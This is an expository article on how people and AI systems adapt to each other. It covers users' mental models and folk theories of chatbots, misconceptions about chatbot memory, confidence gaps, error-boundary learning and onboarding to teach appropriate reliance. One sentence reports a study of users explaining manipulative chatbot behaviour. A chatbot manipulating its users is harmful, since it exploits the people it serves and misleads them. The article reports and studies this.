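# Human Adaptation and Mutual Co-Adaptation in Human-AI Interaction

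## Who adapts to whom: the basic ideas

People adapt to the AI systems they use. They form beliefs about what a system can do, learn how to phrase requests, and rearrange their work around the results. Some AI systems also adapt to their users. Research on adaptation in both directions comes from human-computer interaction, robotics, psychology and machine learning. It covers chatbots, programming tools, and muscle-controlled devices whose software and wearer learn at the same time.

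Suppose a woman uses ChatGPT on a work trip to Singapore. The chatbot stores notes that she photographs wildlife, wants a hotel room with strong air conditioning, and is in Singapore. Weeks later, at home, she asks where to get take-out that evening and receives a list of all-night places in Singapore. After the second such reply, she starts including the name of her town in every request of this kind. The example of the outdated note comes from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which explains why the company rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in 2026. The workaround is hypothetical, but most regular users will recognise something like it.

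Her new habit is an example of *human adaptation*, a lasting change in a person's beliefs, skills, language or habits, made in order to work with a system. The chatbot's notes are an example of *system adaptation*, a change in a system's behaviour made in response to a particular user or group of users. *Co-adaptation* is when human and system adaptation happen together, each in response to the other. If the notes stay wrong and she keeps typing the name of her town, both sides have adapted, but neither is responding to the other any more. Co-adaptation begins when the chatbot corrects its notes based on what she types, and she notices that she can stop typing it.

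There is some evidence for each half of this story separately. On the human side, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* compares newer and long-standing users of the company's chatbot, Claude, and attributes the better results of long-standing users to habits and strategies they have developed. Axios' *America's next class war* (2026) puts the success rate 10% higher among people with six months or more of use, in a study of over a million conversations. The gap is about 4 percentage points after statistical controls for task, model, use case and country, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Claude judged success by reading anonymised transcripts. The study also compares different people rather than following the same people over time, so some of the gap may arise because people who got poor results in their first month stopped using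 Claude.

On the system side, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored from chats with 80 regular users, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers searched the message before each note for wording such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found it in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had written the other 96% unasked. About half the notes (52%) recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. A keyword search misses indirect requests, so 96% is probably a little high, but ChatGPT still wrote far more notes unasked than on request.

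### What can change, and how fast

The two sides change at very different speeds. The paces below are rough, since few studies follow anyone for long enough to measure them.

| Side | What changes | Example | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Beliefs | Concluding that a chatbot forgets everything when a chat closes | One surprising reply can be enough, though a wrong belief can last for years |
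| Person | Language | Naming the town in every request | Within a conversation, then habit over weeks |
| Person | Skills | Knowing which tasks to hand over and how to check them | Months |
| Person | Organisation of work | Changing who drafts and who reviews | Months to years |
| System | Settings | Switching memory off | At once |
| System | Stored facts about the user | A note that she is vegetarian | During a chat, or in the background between chats |
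| System | Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | Retraining on new data | Weeks to months |
| System | Whole version | A new model or a new memory system | Months to a year or more |

ChatGPT's memory has fit several of the system rows over time. When the feature launched in April 2024, the chatbot wrote notes only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) describes a June 2026 version that also revises notes as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore", and gives users a summary page where they can correct the notes. The notes adapt to one person, whereas a chatbot's weights and versions usually change for everybody at once,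 whatever any one user has learned.

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, sorts adaptation by whether it happens within one episode, across sessions, or over a system's whole lifecycle. Its example is an imagined factory aisle that workers share with two delivery robots. Within a shift, a robot leaves more clearance around a technician who cuts corners. Across shifts, it learns from workers who keep waving it aside at the same station. Over months, the workers learn where the robots yield and start to depend on their yielding there. This last change is the slowest, too slow to observe in a study that lasts an afternoon.

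### Mental models

What the workers have learned about the robots is part of a *mental model*, a person's working beliefs about what a system does, how it does it, and where it fails. Donald Norman wrote in 1983 that such models have "predictive and explanatory power" (reproduced in University of Porto's *Mental Models*). UC Irvine's teaching page *Mental models* adds that a person can "execute" a model, or run it in the head to see what would happen. It separates functional models, which are enough for everyday use, from structural models, which help when something breaks and which people rarely acquire from use alone. The traveller back from Singapore has a functional model, because she knows that naming the town improves the answer. With a structural model, she would know that an outdated note was causing the trouble and would correct the note once.

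A user acts on her model because she has nothing else to act on. She must choose her words before she sees the reply, and the choice depends on the reply she expects. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, give this a notation. The superscript shows whom a model describes, and the subscript shows who holds it when that is someone else. So $\mathcal{M}^R$ is the AI agent's own model, including its objectives and the actions open to it, and $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ is the human's belief about that model. The agent's decisions come mainly from its own model. The decisions the human expects come from hers:

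$$\pi_{\mathcal{M}^R} \ \text{(what the agent does)} \qquad \pi_{\mathcal{M}^R_h} \ \text{(what the human expects it to do)}$$

When $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ differs from $\mathcal{M}^R$, she finds the agent's behaviour surprising or incomprehensible, even if it is correct. The agent can respond by explaining itself, which changes $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, or by behaving as she expects. The agent also has an estimate of the human, $\mathcal{M}^H_r$, and ChatGPT's notes are a crude version of it. The notation suits a robot with explicit goals better than a chatbot, whose "own model" nobody can write down. But in both cases the person plans with $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, while the results depend on $\mathcal{M}^R$.

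Users' beliefs about a chatbot's memory can be far from how it works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some believed that memory lasts only as long as one chat window. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data, so they worried about leaks. Several, often those with technical experience, described a process that summarises or selects what to keep, which is fairly close to the truth. Many admitted that they did not know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

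People act on these beliefs. Users who think memory ends with the chat open a new one to "reset" a chatbot that is stuck on a bad instruction. This only partly works, because a new chat drops the old conversation but keeps the stored notes if memory is on. The belief was roughly right about ChatGPT before April 2024, but a product update then made it wrong without users doing anything.

Official guidance does not always correct users' misunderstandings either. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". That is hard to reconcile with the 96% that Dash and colleagues counted, although they note that OpenAI's documentation also mentions unprompted saving. Someone who read only the help page's description, however carefully, would come away with a false model of how memories are saved.

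### Why the subject belongs to AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend or value, without harmful side effects. Most alignment work focuses on changing the AI. Developers collect human preferences, train a model on them and test the result. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue that this leaves out half of the problem. They selected 411 papers from 34,213 publications dated January 2019 to January 2024 and used them to build a framework with two directions, "aligning AI to humans" and "aligning humans to AI".

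They define bidirectional human-AI alignment as a framework of two interconnected processes. Aligning AI to humans means building human specifications into how AI is trained, steered and customised. Aligning humans to AI means studying "human cognitive and behavioral adaptations to AI", to help people understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to it.

Shen and colleagues argue that using AI changes what people want from it, so a system that matched its users' preferences last year may not match them now. They cite a study in which AI assistance changed how writers saw and did their work, which created new requirements for writing assistants. They also argue that a person who cannot tell when an AI system is going wrong cannot stop it, however much effort went into its training. They therefore want training exercises and monitoring tools for people as well as better-behaved AI systems.

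The human direction covers both perception and behaviour. Perception includes AI literacy (the basic competence a non-specialist needs), training courses, explanations of AI output, decisions about how far to trust it, audits for ethical problems, and updating a mental model that no longer fits. Behaviour includes working with AI as an assistant, partner or tutor. The human direction also covers the effects of AI on decisions, creativity, privacy and jobs, as well as society's reactions, including regulation.

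The framework is so broad that it works better as a classification scheme than as a theory. It is also lopsided, because developers have benchmarks, however imperfect, for how well a model's behaviour fits human values, but nobody has an equivalent score for how well a person is aligned to an AI. It is not obvious that anyone should want one. Shen and colleagues count learning when to distrust a system as alignment, so they do not mean obedience, although the phrase suggests it. Whether it is fair to give users this work is a separate dispute.

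Sorting the research into categories exposed gaps. Studies meant to help people understand AI mostly explained individual decisions and seldom taught general skills. Most work on collaboration assumed the AI was less capable than its user, which has quickly become outdated.

The idea drew more than 100 submissions to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and over 100 people to a session at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The organisers, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), report these figures in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* and now describe alignment as "a continuous, reciprocal process of mutual adaptation". This is a stronger claim than the 2024 framework needed. Separate studies of AI changing and of people changing would cover both halves of that framework without showing either side responding to the other.

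### How much evidence there is for mutual adaptation

Such cases are scarce. Moghaddam and Alipour could assign a direction of adaptation to only 27 of their 50 works. People adapt to the system in 12, the system adapts to people in 8, and both adapt in 7. The remaining 23 are single-shot designs in which neither side adapts. Only 11 of the 50 cover more than one episode, although loss of skill, dependence and mutual adjustment take time to appear. Even the seven mutual works differ in kind. They include catalogues of how people and robots learn together, an AI mediator that revises its statements as a group's opinions shift, and a theoretical account of feedback between AI and whole populations.

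Moghaddam and Alipour stopped searching once new papers added no new categories to their scheme, so their review can identify types of mechanism, but seven in fifty is not a rate for the field. They want more such work because, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They attribute this partly to the failure to join sensing, decision and adaptation in one loop. That is plausible, but almost no study measures whether adaptation improves joint performance over time.

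In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) searched three databases for papers on two-way adaptation published before January 2024. They classed 69 of 82 papers as two-way, which mostly reflects what they searched for. Elsewhere they give the total as 77 papers and don't explain the difference. The review is more useful on the quality of the research. Studies up to 2019 had about 20 participants on average, and later ones had about 32. Most of the studies took place in laboratories.

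Kumar and colleagues also found the vocabulary unsettled, with researchers sometimes using "mutual adaptation", "co-adaptation", "co-learning" and "co-evolution" interchangeably. The most careful distinction they report comes from the robotics researcher Emma van Zoelen, who treats co-adaptation as one stage of co-learning. In her account, partners first adjust their behaviour to the task and to each other, then communicate to keep what works. Kumar and colleagues count improved performance in 32 papers. But the samples were small and the studies had no common measure of performance (one based accuracy and efficiency on participants' impressions), so the count is weak evidence that mutual adaptation improves performance.

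Newer results do not yet fill this gap. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that when both partners adapt, "synergy" improves by 46% and robustness in unfamiliar conditions improves by 23%, but the experiments used surrogates instead of people.

People who build or deploy these systems therefore have to answer practical questions with patchy evidence. They need to know what users believe about a system, how to teach them when to rely on it, and how their prompts, programming, speech and teamwork change around it. They also have to decide whether the user or the system should control adaptation, and how to coordinate learning when a person and a machine, such as a muscle interface or a robot, are both adapting. Finally, they have to work out how to update a system without disrupting what people have learned, and when it is fair to ask people to adapt at all.

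## Finding out what users believe about an AI system

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say about a system, how people use it, or how well people predict what it will do next. The table lists the usual methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What the user does | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question or metaphor | Ticks an answer, or completes "a chatbot is like ..." | How common a broad attitude is | Which inputs the user expects to fail |
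| Interview, sometimes with a drawing | Explains or sketches where an answer comes from | Reasons, and gaps the user knows about | Beliefs the user never puts into words; some theories arise only because the interviewer asked |
| Think-aloud session | Talks while doing a task | Whether stated beliefs match behaviour | Habits that take weeks to form |
| Prediction test | Guesses the next output or error, often for money | How accurate the beliefs are | Why the user holds them |

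Users' metaphors for an AI system are quick to collect, but they can come from how the system was presented to them. Someone who calls a chatbot a friend, for example, may be repeating an advertisement. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment with 470 people. Participants watched a short video presenting large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to LLMs, from a list that included having intentions and feeling tired.

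Surveys show that people know chatbots make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate chatbot answers in the previous 30 days. But users also need to know which inputs a system gets wrong. The line between those inputs and the ones it gets right is its *error boundary*, and a user who knows only that chatbots make mistakes knows almost nothing about where that line is.

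About three quarters of those whom Kelley and colleagues asked about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. Watching people work suggests that these checks are often shallow. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, inside a web browser. The students thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. They knew that chatbots invent things and said that anything with real consequences needed checking, but in most cases the presence of a citation was enough to satisfy them. One student, asking about the drawbacks of thyme, judged a link reliable because it seemed to come from the health service. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, the student found that it taught people how to talk to someone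 in distress. An interview alone would have recorded her belief in fact-checking, but not that she had trusted a link without knowing what the site was about.

### Folk theories

A *folk theory* is an informal explanation of how a system works, often shared among users rather than learned from its makers. The best-known examples concern Facebook's news feed. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 users the posts that the feed had left out. More than half had not known that an algorithm selected what they saw, and many had attributed the absence of a friend's posts to the friend. A 2016 follow-up listed ten theories of how the feed chose posts, including that it favoured those popular with everyone.

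Seymour and colleagues found wide agreement among students that Copilot, too, picked its information by popularity, but the students meant different things by popularity. Some meant search rankings, while others meant page traffic, how often a claim recurred across sources, or how earlier users had rated similar answers.

The students had conflicting theories about prompting. Some wrote long prompts because they thought more detailed prompts produced more detailed answers, while others wrote short ones because they thought details got lost in long prompts. They had picked up these ideas through trial and error, friends and social media, and none mentioned Microsoft's guidance. When an answer disappointed them, they often blamed their own wording.

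The most common theory was that Copilot runs a web search and summarises the results. This is roughly right, because Copilot grounds its answers in Bing searches. Copilot's messages, such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", helped the students reach this theory, as did the interviewer's introduction, which used Copilot to look up the day's weather. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often made the same assumption. It is correct only when the chatbot has a search tool and uses it. Otherwise, the model generates the answer from patterns it learned in training.

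Some people think a chatbot learns from every chat, and others think it remembers nothing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) corrects both ideas by distinguishing three kinds of memory. The model's weights hold a compressed form of its training data and don't change during ordinary use. The current prompt holds the conversation and anything the product adds to it, for as long as it fits. Outside the model, the product may store logs, profiles and documents and add parts of them to later prompts. The users in Zhang and colleagues' interviews who thought their chats became training data were confusing these stored records with the weights, although a company may also train a later model on stored chats if its policy allows. Another user pictured earlier text piling up in front of each new question, which describes the prompt fairly well.

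Some users also expect a chatbot to know about itself. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* discusses asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether a particular book was in its training data. On the usual account of how these models work, Gemini cannot look this up because the model stores its weights and not the training texts, so it can answer questions about its own training data no more reliably than questions about ChatGPT's.

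Asking a model about its own abilities works a little better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The experiment left out step-by-step reasoning, so it may understate what newer models can do. None of Seymour and colleagues' students asked Copilot how it produced its answers, but asking probably would not have helped them much.

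Users' folk theories can also cover a system's motives. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that users explained manipulative chatbot behaviour both by speculating about technical design and by attributing goals and social motives to the chatbot. These explanations affected whether users blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves.

### Generalising from a few answers

Most users never work out a theory of how a chatbot functions. They see it answer some questions and guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the *human generalization function* and write it as

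$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

This is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, once the person has seen its answer to another question $x'$.

To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed LLM was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such cases from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates. BERT predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a random case in which the estimate changed gets a higher score than a random case in which it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was correct reached 0.60. In BERT's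 predictions, a wrong answer was more likely to change a person's estimate than a right one (46% against 32%).

This can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A sensible user asks the first model only arithmetic questions and gets only right answers. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, trusts it with all mathematics, and gets wrong answers to a third of the questions if the three kinds are equally common.

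They then scored eight real models on how well their successes matched people's expectations:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the person's belief, and $\alpha$ sets how much failures matter. A user should rely on the model only when $b \geq \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) at $\alpha = 1$, where the threshold is 50%, and the worst (0.379) at $\alpha = 99$, where the threshold is 99%.

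The reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions with BERT simulating people. This threshold weights failures so heavily that the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The simulated users gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it failed, and they gave Alpaca, a far weaker model, nearly the same chance. It is safer to conclude that seeing one answer did very little to help people predict where any of these models would fail.

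One likely reason is that people judge an AI by what they themselves find difficult. In Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), *Human Learning about AI*, people treated an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy, and its successes on tasks that humans find hard, as strong evidence about its overall ability. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust in it more when they were less like the answer a person would expect. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found something similar with images of people near railway tracks. Missing a barely visible person lowered the AI's rating by about 30 points, and missing one a human would easily spot lowered it by about 12 points more.

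How difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) showed that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity before it starts answering can predict whether the answer will be right. Difficulty measured this way differed systematically from human judgments. People also expect an AI that is good or bad at one task to be similarly good or bad at others, and participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) still expected this after seeing contrary evidence.

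In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for a success. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, but errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, and that people may not mind an unexpected pattern of errors if they can see it clearly.

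The bids also changed remarkably little as errors rose fivefold. A risk-neutral person who took the observed success rates at face value would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants had to write their own prompts, which could justify lower bids overall, but hardly such a small change between them.

People project their tastes as well as their sense of difficulty. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then paid them for predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In their model, a person expects the AI to choose

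$$\rho\, a + (1-\rho)\,\bar{a} + r\, b$$

where $a$ is the person's own choice, $\bar{a}$ is the average human choice, and $b$ is how far the AI's actual choice lies from that average. A well-informed person would have $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. The data ruled out both. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals leaned towards their own choice. People with more experience of generative AI predicted no better. A second group of 300 projected themselves onto other people to a similar degree, but predicted them more accurately.

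He and colleagues conclude from the model that a user with these beliefs hands too many decisions to the AI, and that improving the AI can leave her worse off if it leads her to hand over even more.

### The gap between a model's confidence and the user's

Users also have to judge individual answers, usually from their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in an answer with the probability the model assigned to it, which users don't normally see. In the first experiment, 122 people each read answers to 40 questions with the model's ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

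The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues call this the *discrimination gap*. They also report a *calibration gap*, which they measure with expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

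The formula sorts the $N$ estimates into bins $B_m$ by confidence, then averages the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across the bins. If readers are 90% confident in a set of answers and 60% of those answers are right, that bin's error is 0.3. Readers' error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions it came mainly from overconfidence. Some of that overconfidence may reflect the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and a reader used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy.

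A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Readers were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure", so they could interpret stated doubt. But longer explanations raised their confidence without making them better at spotting wrong answers. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. People's own answers did not improve, though. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

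Matching a model's wording to its confidence also passes the errors in that confidence on to users. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that newer models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and underconfident on the easiest tasks.

### Marvin and the error boundary

In ordinary use, people may never find out which of an AI system's answers were wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduces a game in which they find out immediately, so researchers can study how people learn an error boundary. The player must decide whether each box on an assembly line is defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or press "compute", which represents doing the task herself. Computing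 takes time but always gives the right answer. The true answers are random, so players can't get better at judging the boxes and can only learn when Marvin errs.

Accepting correct advice earns $0.04, accepting wrong advice costs $0.16, and computing earns nothing. Marvin starts out right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepts earns, on average,

$$0.8 \times 0.04 - 0.2 \times 0.16 = 0$$

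That is no better than always computing. If Marvin errs on every blue square and on nothing else, a player who knows this boundary computes the blue squares and accepts the rest. That knowledge accounts for all of the player's earnings, which are $0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.032$ dollars an item, or $3.20 over a hundred boxes.

Partial knowledge also helps, and the payoffs favour caution. If half of all blue boxes are squares, a player who distrusts everything blue rejects good advice on a fifth of the boxes but still earns $0.024 an item. A player who knows the rule but overlooks half of the blue squares earns only $0.016, because each wrong acceptance costs four times what a correct one earns.

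Bansal and colleagues found that people learned a boundary more easily when it involved fewer features and no randomness. "Blue squares" is easier than "small blue squares" because there are fewer combinations to rule out. Randomness hurts because a correct answer on a blue square no longer disproves anything: the player's rule may be wrong, or Marvin may have been lucky. (The researchers also used the game to test what happens when an update moves the boundary.)

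Chatbot errors are harder to predict because they depend on many features, some of them invisible to the user, and because the same question can get different answers. Users still form a rough idea of where chatbots fail. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants said that ChatGPT erred most on highly specific or technical topics, and one participant thought it was better at factual questions than at social analysis. They mostly noticed errors on subjects they already knew, where they least needed help. Lessons on failure patterns can improve users' understanding of where chatbots fail, though in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) average accuracy fell in four subjects.

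### Signs of a wrong model, and whether a true one is better

The clearest sign of a wrong mental model, as Zahedi and colleagues noted, is surprise at behaviour that is normal for the system. Another sign is that a user keeps rewording a request the system cannot fulfil and blames herself each time. Some students in Seymour and colleagues' study found the quality of Copilot's answers so erratic that it seemed like a lottery. This impression can mean that the system really is erratic, or that the user is watching the wrong features, as a Marvin player would be if she sorted the boxes by size.

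A user's model can pass all of these tests and still be false. The Marvin player who avoids blue squares has no idea why Marvin fails on them, and would earn nothing extra by finding out. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) similarly argues for treating a chatbot as a character with beliefs and moods, because this predicts its replies more efficiently than facts about computation would. That seems right for everyday use, where a simple model that predicts well is better than a true one too complicated to apply in the middle of a task.

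But users also apply their mental models where they have never tested the predictions. Thinking of a chatbot as a character makes it natural to ask it what it was trained on and to believe the reply. Thinking of Copilot as a search engine worked well for its users until they wanted to check an answer. Many then used a search engine, where they risked consulting the same pages Copilot had just summarised.

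Memory is the clearest example of why users need accurate beliefs about an AI system, because a false belief about memory can last for years without causing a bad reply. Dash and colleagues list stored notes, one of which records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money troubles and limited access to doctors. Someone who thinks a chatbot forgets each conversation when it closes would have no reason to look for such a note or delete it.

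## Teaching people when to rely on AI

Training can correct some of these beliefs before they cause trouble. *Onboarding* introduces people to one tool, including the cases it gets wrong. *AI literacy* is general knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, together with habits that carry over from one tool to the next. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) lists two such habits, writing precise prompts and verifying output before using it.

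Onboarding should teach people the weaknesses of a specific AI system, while literacy courses should make them more willing to question any system's answers and better at checking them. For example, onboarding for a traffic-light detector can teach people that it often misses lights when a picture contains only a few. A literacy course could not teach this because the weakness is specific to one system, and the lesson may become outdated when the developers update the detector.

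### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* avoids both. Training that reduces over-reliance can easily increase under-reliance.

Suppose an AI tool gives advice on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. When users reject its advice, they work out their own answer and are right 60% of the time. If they accept $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, the number of cases they get right is, on average,

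$$R + 0.6\,(100 - R - W)$$

| Users | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72 | 14 | 10% | 70% | 80.4 |
| After selective training | 68 | 6 | 15% | 30% | 83.6 |
| After training that only breeds distrust | 52 | 6 | 35% | 30% | 77.2 |

Both courses cut over-reliance from 70% to 30%, so they would look equally effective in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the distrustful users get fewer cases right than the AI alone, which gets 80. On average, users gain 0.6 of a case for each additional wrong answer they reject and lose 0.4 for each additional right answer they reject. Both courses therefore gain 4.8 cases, but selective training loses 1.6 and distrust loses 8. The example probably overstates the benefit of both courses, because cases an AI gets wrong can be hard for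 people too, and users may then be right less than 60% of the time.

Studies have to decide what counts as relying on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with lay participants on judgements about tutoring, counted a person as over-relying whenever both they and the AI got a question wrong. By this measure, even a control group that saw no AI suggestions can "over-rely", since people make mistakes unaided. Wrong suggestions raised the rate significantly above the control group's, and only that increase can be attributed to the AI's suggestions.

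Reliance is even harder to count with chatbots, because users have to apply an answer as well as accept it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) sorted 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In the most common outcome (66 conversations), students followed correct guidance and still got the question wrong. The paper concludes that students did not over-rely, because they ignored correct suggestions in 46 conversations, more often than they followed incorrect ones. However, in another 46 conversations, they followed a correct but irrelevant suggestion and got the question wrong. Counting those as over-reliance would reverse the conclusion.

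### How onboarding works

Designing an onboarding procedure starts with finding out what users need to know. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted an overall picture of the system at the start, including its known strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to optimise. An explanation of a single prediction would not give them this picture, which they compared to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek.

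*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides the overall picture in a "human-AI card", based partly on the pathologists' study. The card for a traffic-light detector lists the detector's inputs, outputs, training data and objective. It also gives accuracy on blurred road photographs, which is 78% for the AI and 72% for people. The AI's accuracy is 90% on pictures with more than five traffic lights, 86% on pictures with none, and only 62% on pictures with one to four.

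After the card, users practise on examples, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then take a test on new cases. The test gives no feedback because it should resemble ordinary work, where nobody marks each answer. The practice examples need to be chosen carefully, because random ones may include no AI errors. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 63% of training sessions with nine random examples would contain no errors ($0.95^9 \approx 0.63$).

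### Choosing teaching examples by algorithm

To choose examples automatically, a designer needs a theory of how people generalise from them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that people remember the lesson of each example and apply it to similar cases. On anything unfamiliar, they fall back on their old habits:

$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{weighted vote of the taught examples near } z & \text{if there are any} \\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

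Here $z$ is the new case, $r(z) = 1$ means letting the AI answer, and $g_0$ is the person's habit before training. Examples that are more similar to the new case have more weight in the vote. Each example also has a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for that example's lesson to apply.

The algorithm first labels each case in a dataset by whether the person or the AI is more likely to get it right. It then tries each case as a teaching example, with different radii, and keeps the combination that most reduces the simulated learner's errors. It repeats this until it has enough examples. Most or all of the cases inside a radius must have the same label, which keeps the lessons clear.

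If all of them must match, the method comes with a guarantee. Let $L(\varnothing)$ be the learner's errors without teaching, $L(D_m)$ the errors after the chosen examples, and $L(D^*)$ the errors after the best possible set. Then

$$L(\varnothing) - L(D_m) \;\geq\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\bigl(L(\varnothing) - L(D^*)\bigr)$$

so the chosen examples achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement. This holds for the simulated learner, and for people only as far as they learn in the same way.

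The lessons have four stages. The trainee first answers a question, or lets the AI answer it, and then sees the correct answer and the AI's. Next, the trainee sees two contrasting examples and the most characteristic words of similar questions, which show where else the lesson applies. Finally, the trainee writes a rule for when to trust the AI.

To test the lessons on people, Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 crowdworkers, 50 for each of three conditions, and gave them questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. People in the teaching condition worked through nine examples and then answered 15 new questions. They scored 58.2 on F1, a measure of how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. People with no teaching scored nearly the same, 57.6, but they had the advantage of seeing the AI's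 answers before deciding whether to use them, which the taught group did not.

Teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves. On questions they kept, the taught group scored 67.6, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group. But on questions they handed to the AI, the taught group did worse, scoring 50.7 compared with 57.8.

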